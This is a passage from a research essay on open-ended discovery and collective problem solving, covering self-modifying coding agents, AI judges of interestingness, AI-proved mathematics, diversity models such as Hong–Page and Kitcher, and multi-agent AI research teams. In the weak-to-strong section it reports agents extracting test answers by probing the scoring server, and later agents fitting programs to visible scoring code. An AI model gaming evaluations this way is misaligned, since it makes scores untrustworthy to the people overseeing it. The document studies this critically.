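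| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps the archive, but the starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps no archive and always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The bottom row is a weak test of whether an archive helps, because that search always continues from its latest version and has to build on every mistake, even when an earlier version was better. The fairer comparison is with the version that always modifies the best agent, which closed about two-thirds of the gap between the starting agent and the full system.

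The remaining advantage of about ten percentage points is encouraging but uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on no more than 200 SWE-bench tasks, and a score of 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Luck during the search adds further uncertainty. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the comparison versions have only one figure each. A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks, so repeating it is slow.

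Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, which is a reason to think the advantage is real. A greedy search would have abandoned that line at the first drop in score, but the archive kept it available.

Letting the agents modify themselves helped about as much as choosing varied parents did. When the starting agent made all the changes, progress was quick at first and then slowed. An archive can preserve promising agents, but it doesn't improve the program that edits them.

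This system keeps a varied archive of agents but never chooses its own problems. Each run uses a single benchmark, so the system belongs with the searches for a fixed score. Its improvements did carry over to another benchmark, as the best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent, but both benchmarks test programming. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that working towards a single objective separates their system from truly open-ended processes, and they suggest letting the tasks evolve alongside the agents, which POET had already done with obstacle courses.

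The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure taken over a *clade*, meaning an agent and all its descendants. An agent that scores poorly can then count as valuable because its descendants do well. This partly answers the complaint that objectives undervalue stepping stones, but the search has to produce some descendants before it can judge an agent by them.

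The Darwin Gödel Machine also cannot change its own rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a newer system, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and that this has improved performance in several domains. The paper calls such systems fully open-ended, but they still need tasks to improve at, and a better editing procedure doesn't provide them.

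### Who judges what is interesting?

One way to supply new goals is to ask a language model which ones are interesting. The best-known example is OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness). The idea is that a model trained on human writing has learned much of what people find worthwhile, so it could reject the telephone-number puzzle without anyone having to write a formula for which problems are pointless.

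But the model's judgments then limit the search. If it rates a problem as uninteresting, no solver ever works on it, and whatever the problem might have led to is never found. These mistakes are also hard to notice, because the record shows solvers' failed attempts but not whether a rejected problem would have been worth trying.

In *Stateful Discovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) took 40 data-analysis tasks from existing benchmarks and removed the questions. An agent received only the data and a description of the files, and had to decide what to investigate. One dataset, for example, recorded how quickly and accurately people with and without dyslexia read. The agent kept a written record of the patterns it had noticed, the rival explanations it was considering and the evidence for each. After every investigation, it used this record to decide whether to keep investigating the same pattern,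 switch to another or stop.

The team had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rate each resulting claim from 1 to 5 on how well the evidence supported it and, separately, on whether it added understanding beyond a simple first analysis of the same data. Both ratings are necessary because a correct statement of an average is well supported but adds little understanding. The same model preferred the new agent's set of claims to its closest rival's in 31 of 40 tasks.

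This result is promising for a single agent with a well-organized memory, but it shows only that the agent produced claims that Gemini rated as valuable. Support for a claim is fairly easy to check against the data. Value is much more a matter of judgement, and another model or a researcher might have ranked the claims differently.

Several judges with different tastes could reduce the limit but not remove it. Suppose each of four judges overlooks half of the promising problems, and a problem gets a solver if at least one judge likes it. If the judges' mistakes are independent, all four will overlook only 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the promising problems. If the judges are effectively copies of one another, the figure stays at 50%. Extra judges also let through more worthless problems. If each judge approves 10% of them, four independent judges will together approve 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

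How the judges' ratings are combined also matters. If one judge rates a problem 9 out of 10 and the other three rate it 1, its average is 3, and it loses to a problem that all four rate 5. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) works roughly like this. Models from four families (OpenAI's, Claude, GLM and DeepSeek) compare pairs of open problems by importance, and a statistical model merges their judgements into one ranking. This is a sensible way to find problems that most judges consider important, but a problem that only one family favours will usually rank low. To benefit from differences between the judges, a search would have to give each judge its own share of the budget. Lexicase selection does something similar by putting a different part of the task first each time.

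The AI version of Picbreeder is a partial test of this idea, since a model given a thousand written personalities produced a more varied collection than the plain model. But the personalities all used the same model, and the experiment measured how different the pictures looked, not whether they led to anything. It supports the claim that several tastes widen a search, but gives little evidence about whether they find better problems. A stronger test would give judges from different model families separate budgets and check which of their chosen problems proved fruitful.

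Even very different judges all learn what is interesting from what people have already written, so they may all overlook a question that depends on a concept nobody has yet. Adding more judges would probably reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

### Mathematics by direct attack

Recent mathematics is the best evidence against the claim that ambitious goals can't be reached by aiming at them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months before December. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used its internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

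These results are a step towards the fair test that the argument against objectives has always lacked. The Riemann hypothesis was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics long before anyone proved it, so nobody can call it a modest goal in hindsight. A comparison with a search that had the same resources but no such goals is still missing.

A large release from OpenAI in October shows that a simple setup can be enough to attack open problems directly. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published 372 results. The model fully solved 63% of the problems behind those results and solved special cases of another 27%. The proofs cover 90 of the 500 problems in the ProofAtlas ranking. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by checking many cases. OpenAI says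 that a single agent with a single prompt produced almost all of the results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, too little for the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before.

So one agent with one goal can solve many hard problems that others have posed. But the project had thousands of goals, and more than nine in ten of them led to no published result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, all the attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 per published result. At that price, OpenAI could try every problem without knowing beforehand which ones its model could solve.

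The company did rely on other people to know which problems were worth solving. Mathematicians with different interests had posed the 4,000 problems over many years, and had also developed much of the theory that the model learned. This varied collection of goals therefore came from a large population, even though a single agent could work on each problem. The successes tested whether an agent could solve problems that people had already chosen, though this doesn't prove that only a population could have produced such a collection.

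In September 2026, before that release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major open problems but argue that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify, sometimes until an undergraduate could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false answers will replace this process. They also say that years of training are meant to teach people to formulate new questions, and that a system that produces only answers may undermine this.

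This is the stepping-stone argument applied to a whole profession. If a proof matters mostly for what people can build on it, counting solved problems measures the wrong thing. However, the declaration includes no measurements to show that ideas in AI proofs lead to less new work than ideas in human ones. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but points out that standards of understanding have changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects that it may likewise take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces.

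The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) takes a similar view of the October results in *The Mathocalypse*. He knows of no direct practical use for any of them, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them. If so, a narrow search for a proof can also produce stepping stones, provided that someone builds on them. Aaronson allows that AI models might do that work too, though he would prefer people to stay at the centre of it.

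It is much less clear that AI can do the part of research that comes before a well-posed problem. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Mathematical results are unusually easy to verify. About 42% of the results in OpenAI's release came with a complete proof that a computer can check, but there is no such check for whether a question was worth asking. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

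That result is more relevant to open-ended discovery than another solved conjecture would be. But it comes from early tests, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat as models improve. We also can't tell from a rejected paper which part of the research went wrong. The agents may have chosen poor questions, or chosen good ones and done careless experiments. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give the same solver some questions chosen by experts and some chosen by AI, hide where each came from, and see which answers other people later build on.

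## When do groups of researchers find more than individuals?

Human researchers both pose and answer questions, and most work in groups. Philosophers of science, economists and cultural evolution researchers have studied when a group finds more than its best members would. In nearly all their models and experiments, everyone already agrees on what counts as a good answer, so the results are about finding answers rather than choosing questions. But they separate the effects of different kinds of diversity better than the history of science can.

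### The Hong–Page theorem

Suppose an organization tests 1,000 applicants on a hard problem and wants to hire 20 of them. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) gives conditions under which a group of 20 applicants chosen at random does better than a group of 20 top scorers.

In their model, X is a finite set of possible solutions, and V gives each solution a value between 0 and 1. A problem solver is a function φ that starts from a solution x and returns φ(x), the place where that solver gets stuck. A solver's ability is the average of V(φ(x)) over all starting points. The theorem makes these assumptions:

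1. All solvers use the same V, and only one solution, x*, has the top value of 1.
2. A solver never returns anything worse than its starting point, and running it again from where it stopped changes nothing.
3. Every solver fails to reach x* from at least one starting point.
4. For every solution other than x*, at least one solver can move on from it.
5. One solver has a higher ability than all the others.
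6. A group stops only where every member is stuck. For example, members could take turns, each starting where the last one stopped.
7. The organization picks solvers independently at random. Every type of solver has some chance at each pick, and the same type can come up any number of times.

The theorem states that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ < N such that a group of N₁ randomly picked solvers does better than a group of the N₁ best solvers from a random pool of N.

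Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives an example with four solutions and three solvers:

| Start | Value | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 is the best, averaging 0.75, while Solvers 2 and 3 each average 0.69. Ten copies of Solver 1 still average 0.75 because they all get stuck in the same place. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d. Solvers 2 and 3 together average 0.81, more than any number of copies of Solver 1, because Solver 3 gets from a to b and Solver 2 gets from b to c.

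If all three types are equally likely, ten random picks include both Solver 1 and Solver 2 about 96.5% of the time. But a thousand random picks will include roughly 333 copies of Solver 1, so the best ten of the thousand will all be copies of Solver 1.

The general proof has the same two parts. First, if m is the chance of picking the rarest type of solver, the chance that n random picks are all stuck at a given wrong solution is at most (1 − m)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Second, the top N₁ solvers in a large enough pool are all copies of the best one, which by assumption sometimes fails.

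Hong and Page also ran a simulation with 2,000 points in a circle, each given a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tried them in turn, moved whenever a step led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best solvers averaged 92.56 and teams of ten random solvers averaged 94.53. But choosing solvers at random lowered individual ability only slightly. In one typical run, the best of all the solvers scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

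### Thompson's critique and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She first shows that the theorem is false as stated. If two solutions have equal values, some solvers can move back and forth between them without improving anything. The fourth assumption then holds, but the whole group can still get stuck. Grim, Singer and colleagues write in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) that an extra condition on ties easily fixes this.

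Thompson's second objection is that the repaired theorem is trivial. It assumes that all the solvers together always find the answer and that the best one alone doesn't, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. The random group also has to be large enough to contain copies of practically every type of solver. Thompson's illustration has six types and compares 50 random picks with the best 50 from a pool of 10,000. Such a pool contains many identical copies of each type, but an employer can't hire copies of the same person. Even ten human experts with similar training would divide up the work, unlike ten copies of an algorithm.

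This objection seems right. The theorem explains how a group can get past the point where its best member stops, but it gives no reason to expect that a random team of real people will. Romaniega adds that a group needs someone who can make progress where the others can't, and that just being different isn't enough. In the example above, Solver 3 differs from Solver 1 but adds nothing to a team that already includes Solver 1.

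Thompson's third objection is that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. Computer scientists have long used randomness to improve algorithms. Teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than a typical random team. But that measure treats the step lengths (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although only their order differs. Grim and colleagues built teams that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these teams beat the random ones. This is good evidence that the random teams did well because their members had more different step lengths between them.

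Grim and colleagues also confirmed the original result. Across 1,000 random circles, nine random solvers averaged 94.82 and the nine best averaged 92.53, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. However, they found that the solvers that did best on one random circle did no better than others on the next, so their high scores came from luck rather than expertise.

A smoothed version of the circle models problems where expertise carries over. Only some of the points get random values, and straight lines connect them. Once these points were more than about four places apart on average, the best performers beat the random team, though only slightly (0.760 against 0.756 at an average distance of six). When solvers could also use much longer steps, the random team won again. As a rough rule, random teams did better if the longest available step was at least three times the average distance between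 the random points. Varied teams therefore have an advantage when there are many methods to choose from and the best performers all use similar ones.

The simulation needs a team only because each solver is limited to three step lengths. One solver that could use all twelve would get stuck only where a team covering all twelve would. Thompson points out that a solver could also check all 2,000 points. The limit on step lengths is realistic for people, since nobody can master every speciality, but it may be much less realistic for a machine.

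### Dividing the work between two methods

A group can also fail because its members all make the same sensible choice. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. If each chemist picks the more promising method, nobody builds models, and the group has no other method under way if X-rays fail.

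Kitcher writes the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it as p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance of success with unlimited effort, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one method will work, so the two chances can be added. With N chemists in total, the best number to put on the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

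Suppose there are 100 chemists, k is 0.05, and p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models. The formula gives n ≈ 57.

| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 59.6% |
| 72 | 28 | 81.0% |
| 57 | 43 | 83.0% |
| 50 | 50 | 82.6% |

Everyone rates model-building as half as good a method as X-rays, but the 43 model-builders still help more than they would by switching, because the hundredth person on X-rays adds almost nothing. A small community has less reason to split. With these numbers, a group of fewer than 15 chemists should put everyone on X-rays.

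Kitcher considers two ways to get people onto the weaker method. One is a "philosopher-monarch", who knows how promising each method is and can order scientists into the 57–43 split. The other is a prize. Suppose only the person who solves the problem gets the prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If all 100 chemists use X-rays, each has about a 0.6% chance of winning, while the first to switch to models would have about 1.5%. Chemists keep switching until it no longer improves their chances, which with these numbers happens when 72 use X-rays and 28 use models. As a group, selfish chemists are therefore nearly as likely to solve the problem as the monarch's subjects, and much more likely than chemists who each choose the most promising method.

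The prize doesn't always draw chemists to different methods. Some methods may achieve almost nothing until enough people use them, so no single chemist gains by switching first. Kitcher suggests that laboratories can solve this problem, because a director can move a whole team at once. In that case, the director's authority makes the community more varied.

Kitcher's model supports pursuing a variety of methods, but a single authority can arrange this at least as well as competition can. The chemists don't need different training or beliefs. The authority does need accurate estimates, which Kitcher assumes it has. Chemists competing for a prize also need to know roughly how promising each method is and how many people are using it.

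### Why hearing less can help

In practice, researchers have to learn how good each option is, and they get evidence only about the options they try. This is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. *Wisdom of Crowds vs. Groupthink* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2010) describes it as repeatedly choosing between actions whose payoffs follow unknown probabilities.

Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used a model of this kind, borrowed from economics, to study how much researchers should share. A medical version works like this:

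1. An old treatment is known to work half the time. A new one works with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, and the doctors don't know which. In fact, it is the better treatment.
2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new treatment is better. Those above 50% give it to their next n patients, and the others use the old one.
3. Doctors see their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. If the new treatment works for s out of n patients, they multiply their odds that it is better by ((0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε))^(2s − n).
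4. They choose again, and the process repeats.

If every doctor's confidence in the new treatment falls to 50% or below, they all stop using it. They then get no further evidence about it, so the mistake is permanent.

Suppose ε is 0.001, and a doctor tries the new treatment on 1,000 patients. On average it will help 501 of them, but about 3% of the time it will help 470 or fewer. A result of 470 multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by about 0.79. A colleague who was 55% confident would drop to 49% and stop using the treatment, unless other results offset this one. If all the doctors share everything, one unlucky result can lead many of them to stop at the same time. If each hears from only two neighbours, doctors elsewhere keep testing the treatment and have time to discover that it works.

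With ten doctors and ε = 0.001, the chance that the community settles on the better treatment rises from 89% with full sharing to 97% when each doctor hears from only two others. The tendency of sparsely connected communities to settle on the wrong answer less often is called the *Zollman effect*. Zollman found that these communities also take longer to settle, because accurate results spread as slowly as misleading ones.

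*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, reran the simulations with other settings and found a clear benefit from sparse networks only in a narrow range, where learning is especially hard because there are few researchers, the samples are small and the options differ only slightly. On average, one batch of results raises the log odds of the correct hypothesis by about 8nε², where n is the number of trials in the batch and ε is the difference between the options' success rates. If ε is 0.01 instead of 0.001, each batch provides a hundred times as much evidence, so a misleading run of results rarely lasts long enough to make everyone give up on the better option.

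A community usually can't tell whether its own problem falls in that range, so it would be a mistake to tell scientists to share less because of this model. The more general lesson is to keep testing several options for a while before settling on one, which modellers call *transient diversity*. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that whatever keeps researchers from agreeing too early can also keep them from adopting a good theory quickly.

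The doctors' mistake also has a simpler remedy. They abandon the new treatment because each of them uses only what currently seems best. A planner who gave it to half the patients regardless of anyone's opinion, as in a clinical trial, would keep getting evidence about it. The doctors could then share all their results without giving up on the new treatment too early. But half the patients would get the worse treatment during the trial.

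### Experiments on partial connection

People don't follow a fixed rule as the simulated doctors do, and experiments with real groups have given conflicting results.

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, compared groups of the same size in a computer-based task that let people build new solutions from earlier ones. In fully connected groups, where everyone could learn from everyone else, participants tended to copy whoever was most successful, so these groups soon lost most of their variety. Partially connected groups kept more kinds of solution and later produced complex ones that no fully connected group found. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* points out that groups in this kind of experiment build up knowledge separately before they combine it.

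Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found the opposite. They ran 256 online games in which groups of 16 people searched a hidden map for oil. Each player chose locations over 15 rounds and could see what three others had tried and earned. The networks differed in how many links separated the players, and so in how fast news travelled. Groups in which news travelled faster earned more, even though Mason and Watts had designed the map to favour slow networks.

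The tasks reward different things. In the oil game, a good location is worth just as much to someone who copies it, and nobody has to combine two locations to find a better one, so the group usually loses little if everyone abandons a poor area. In Derex and Boyd's task, the most complex solutions drew on separate lines of development. If everyone copies the line that is ahead, the other line is lost and the two can no longer be combined. Only a group whose members are partly separated would keep both lines.

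The two studies also measured success differently. Fast copying raises a score based on what every player earns, because it brings the weakest players up to the level of the best. For discovery, the best single find may matter more, since other people can copy it later. In one simulation in *Copy or collaborate?*, the approach that produced the best single solution also produced the worst average.

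Whether fast or slow networks do better also depends on how people copy. In the simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016), fast networks did better when people copied the most common solution among their contacts, and slow networks did better when people copied the most successful person. This fits Derex and Boyd's result, but it can't fully explain the conflict, because the oil players could also see who was earning the most.

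The review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports modelling which suggests that an intermediate amount of contact can be best, because with too many links people stop producing different solutions, and with too few they never combine them. The oil game compared several partly connected networks, and even the fastest gave each player only three of 15 possible neighbours. It therefore doesn't show that everyone should see everything, and the other experiment doesn't show that isolation is good.

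The same review's example from outside the laboratory is the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers in Central Africa who live in scattered camps with occasional contact between them. One study recorded 32 medicinal plants that they used, and no individual knew all of them. Partial connection would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the separation between camps caused the knowledge to grow.

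A group's success also depends on whether members who work near one another share abilities or knowledge. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated groups whose members differed in either ability or knowledge. Mixing members of different abilities was best from the start. But over the long run, groups did better when members with similar knowledge worked near one another, because each cluster kept its own ideas and the whole network stayed varied. A university with separate departments may therefore preserve more variety than one that mixes every speciality in every office.

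### What a single planner could arrange

These results suggest that a group has an advantage when its members start from different places, have limited contact while they work, and share their findings later. In *Copy or collaborate?*, simulated groups that worked together first and copied the best solution afterwards explored widely and achieved a high average. A research director could plan the timing fairly easily, for example by keeping two teams apart for a year and then bringing them together. Competing laboratories might be worse at sharing findings, since each has a reason to hide its results until it can claim the prize.

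Limited contact requires separate memories, at least for people. A chemist who works on X-rays in the morning and models in the afternoon can't forget what the morning's photographs suggested, but two chemists can avoid sharing their ideas even if they have the same employer. A program with separate stores of information might achieve the same thing. Without such separation, machines may behave like Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups, and AI teams that share a memory do tend to converge.

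A planner can also assign people to different starting points, as Kitcher's monarch does, but only to methods that the planner knows about and takes seriously. In the example with 100 chemists, suppose the monarch wrongly thinks that models have a 0.4% chance of working even with unlimited effort, when the true figure is 30%. The best plan by that estimate puts everyone on X-rays, and the chance of success falls to 59.6%. If five chemists ignored the plan and built models anyway, the chance would rise to about 66%.

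A cautious planner could reserve five places for methods that look hopeless, but somebody would still have to suggest the right method. Kitcher gives the example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force was strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, above all Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. A planner who trusted the best available physics would have had good reason to assign those geologists to other work.

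## Do teams of AI agents discover more than one agent working alone?

An AI company can run the same research project twice with AI agents and change only how it organizes them. Copies of one model start out identical, and the company can log what each copy reads and writes. AI teams could therefore provide controlled comparisons that the history of science can't, since nobody can rerun the 1930s with du Toit assigned to other work.

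Few projects have compared a team with a single agent using the same total compute. Four agents usually use about four times as much compute as one, so a team may get a better result only because it searches more.

### Nine copies of Claude

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem from AI safety. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a small language model takes the place of the people. It labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learns from those labels. The problem is to find a training method that makes the larger model perform almost as well as it would if all the labels were correct.

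The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (a − w) / (s − w).

Here w is the small model's accuracy, s is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and a is the larger model's accuracy after training with the new method. If w is 60%, s is 80% and a is 70%, the method has recovered half of the gap between w and s, so the PGR is 0.5.

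Each agent had its own workspace, where it proposed methods and ran experiments. It could submit predictions to a server an unlimited number of times and get back a PGR each time. The agents also posted findings on a shared forum and could download one another's code.

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents. Each agent in the first team got a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or weighting some training examples more than others. The agents in the second team got no directions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the second team's score as almost triple the human baseline, which puts it just under 0.69.

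| Researchers | Best PGR |
|---|---|
| Two people, seven days, four existing methods | 0.23 |
| Nine agents without assigned directions | just under 0.69 |
| Nine agents with different directions | 0.97 |

The team with directions reached its score within five days. That added up to 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

To measure how varied the agents' ideas were, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' current ideas, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of agents working in family i. If nine agents work in nine different families, H is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. If seven work on self-training and two on data filtering, H is about 0.76 bits, and if all nine work in one family, it is 0.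 Entropy soon collapsed in the team without directions, as its agents crowded into a few families, but stayed higher in the team with directions.

The more varied team also did much better. But there was only one team in each condition, and because teammates shared their findings, we can't treat the nine agents as nine independent tests. The starting directions may also have helped because each one hinted at a kind of method that might work. Researchers could separate the effect of the hints from the effect of variety by giving every agent the whole list of directions. If that team did just as well, the hints would matter more than the differences between the agents.

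The experiment also had no single-agent condition. It compared two ways of organizing nine agents, so it doesn't show whether nine agents with directions would beat one agent that worked through the same directions in turn. The human baseline can't substitute for a single-agent condition, because the two researchers tuned four methods from earlier papers, whereas the agents could invent their own and had far more working time.

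The agents' unlimited submissions also make the scores harder to interpret. Some agents trained the same model with many random seeds and kept whichever scored best. Others worked out the correct answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction and checking whether the PGR went up. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries produced by cheating, but even agents that didn't cheat could adjust their methods to suit the test.

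Wen and colleagues therefore tried the team's methods, one of which was almost perfect on the original test, on new problems. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, both well above the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. They then tried one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78 in the original task, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within random variation. They suspect that their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude.

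In earlier trials, Wen and colleagues also found that the specificity of the directions matters. When Claude wrote a large pool of detailed research ideas in advance, the ideas again clustered around self-training, and the agents made much less progress. The agents also did worse with a fixed workflow. They did best when they started in different places and could then choose their own experiments. These trials were smaller and less formal than the main comparison, so they are weaker evidence.

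### One agent against four

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a team of agents with a single agent. In the CORAL system, coding agents work for hours on a problem with a fixed scoring method. Each agent has its own copy of the code and its own context, the text it takes as input. All the agents can read a shared folder containing every past attempt and its score, notes on what worked, and reusable tools. The system also prompts them to write notes after each attempt, organize the notes from time to time, and try something different after five attempts without progress.

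The most striking result came from a task Anthropic published, which is to rewrite a short program so that a processor runs it in as few clock cycles as possible. The original program takes 147,734 cycles, and the fastest known version took 1,363. All three methods in the table, including the open-source OpenEvolve, used Claude Opus 4.6.

| Method | Programs evaluated | Evaluations that improved the best score | Fewest cycles |
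|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 363 | 12 | 2,740 |
| CORAL, one agent | 56 | 24 | 1,350 |
| CORAL, four agents | 596 | 54 | 1,103 |

The team needed 18% fewer cycles than the single agent, but it evaluated more than ten times as many programs. Qu and colleagues let the runs on this task continue until they converged, so the single agent used fewer evaluations partly because it stalled sooner. Someone with a larger budget could start the single agent again after it stalled.

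Qu and colleagues therefore also compared the team with the best of four separate single-agent runs, and the team won on all three tasks they tried. This is much better evidence that working together helps, because both sides had four agents. However, the team may still have had a larger budget. If each separate run stopped after about 56 evaluations, as in the table, the four runs would have used 224 in total, against 596 for the team. Teams may do better partly because their members keep one another from stalling, and partly because they make more attempts.

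The agents seem to have helped one another by sharing programs to build on. About 36% of the team's attempts started from another agent's program, and 17% of these set a new record, compared with 9% of all attempts. This implies a rate of only about 4.5% for the remaining attempts. Attempts that built on another agent's work produced 66% of all new records.

However, agents are most likely to borrow good programs, and good programs may be better starting points whoever wrote them. We would have to assign starting programs at random to know whether borrowing itself caused the improvement. On a second task, packing irregular shapes into a grid, half of the attempts that started from another agent's program set a record, but there were only about eight such attempts.

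A single agent can also build on what it saves in a shared folder. When Qu and colleagues stopped the lone agent from writing notes and tools, its best program took 1,601 cycles instead of 1,350. That 251-cycle loss is about as large as the 247-cycle gain from using four agents. A researcher who wants better results from one agent might therefore start by improving its memory.

The four agents had the same model, the same instructions and access to the same information, so they could differ only through chance and through what each had done so far. To measure how much they differed, Qu and colleagues took keywords from the agents' descriptions of their attempts and, for each pair of agents, divided the number of keywords both had used by the number either had used. The average was 0.43 on the clock-cycle task. If two agents use equally many keywords, an overlap of 0.43 means that each shares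 60% of its keywords with the other, so the average doesn't support Qu and colleagues' conclusion that more than half of each agent's vocabulary was unique. All four agents also ended up with programs that took 1,103 cycles.

### The same comparison at equal cost

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) retested CORAL in *Where Autonomy Belongs* while developing a rival system, EvoTrias. They used a different model, GLM-5.2, and ran the one-agent and four-agent versions three times each. The four-agent version cost 3.9 times as much as the one-agent version. In a second comparison, they gave both versions the same number of tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run.

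| Budget | Agents | Circle packing | Signal processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same running time | One | 2.6234 | 0.664 |
| Same running time | Four | 2.6342 | 0.708 |
| Same number of tokens | One | 2.6266 | 0.678 |
| Same number of tokens | Four | 2.6216 | 0.689 |

Circle packing is the problem from the AlphaEvolve work, and the signal-processing task is to write a program that filters noise out of a signal. Higher scores are better on both tasks. With equal time, the team scored higher on both. With equal tokens, the single agent scored slightly higher on one task and the team on the other, but both gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. In this test, most of the team's advantage came from using more tokens.

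This comparison favours the single agent in one respect, because it could work for about three hours while the team used up its tokens in 41 to 47 minutes. Four agents may need time to find different things before they have much to share. Similarly, ThetaEvolve's larger databases became useful only late in a search. The team clearly won on the clock-cycle task, where the runs were long, which fits this explanation, but nobody has repeated that task with equal tokens.

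The team's advantage also depended on whether the agents could read the code that scored their programs. When Ai and colleagues left this code visible on the signal task, one agent scored 0.793 and four scored 0.789. The agents could see the test signals and fit their programs to them. With the code hidden, one agent scored 0.664 and four scored 0.708. The programs the team wrote with the code hidden scored lower on the original signals than those it wrote with the code visible, but higher on new kinds of signal (0.731 against 0.711). A high score from a team is therefore weak evidence of discovery if its members could see how the test worked.

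### Why shared memory can make agents alike

*SWARMRESEARCH* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that coding agents left to work for hours tend to settle on one approach and then make small changes to it. The paper suggests two reasons. First, the agent's context fills up with its own work on that approach, which makes it less likely to think of a different one. Second, the agent usually edits a single program, keeping each improvement and undoing each failure, so the search becomes greedy.

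Adding agents that share a memory doesn't necessarily solve this. According to Virk and colleagues, when the agents see that one of them has found a better solution, they all abandon their own work to improve it. Derex and Boyd's fully connected human groups lost their variety in much the same way. CORAL's instructions probably make the problem worse. When an agent stalls, CORAL prompts it to look for a fundamentally different approach, but also to study the top three attempts and restart from the highest-scoring one.

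SwarmResearch, the system that Virk and colleagues built, keeps the lines of search apart:

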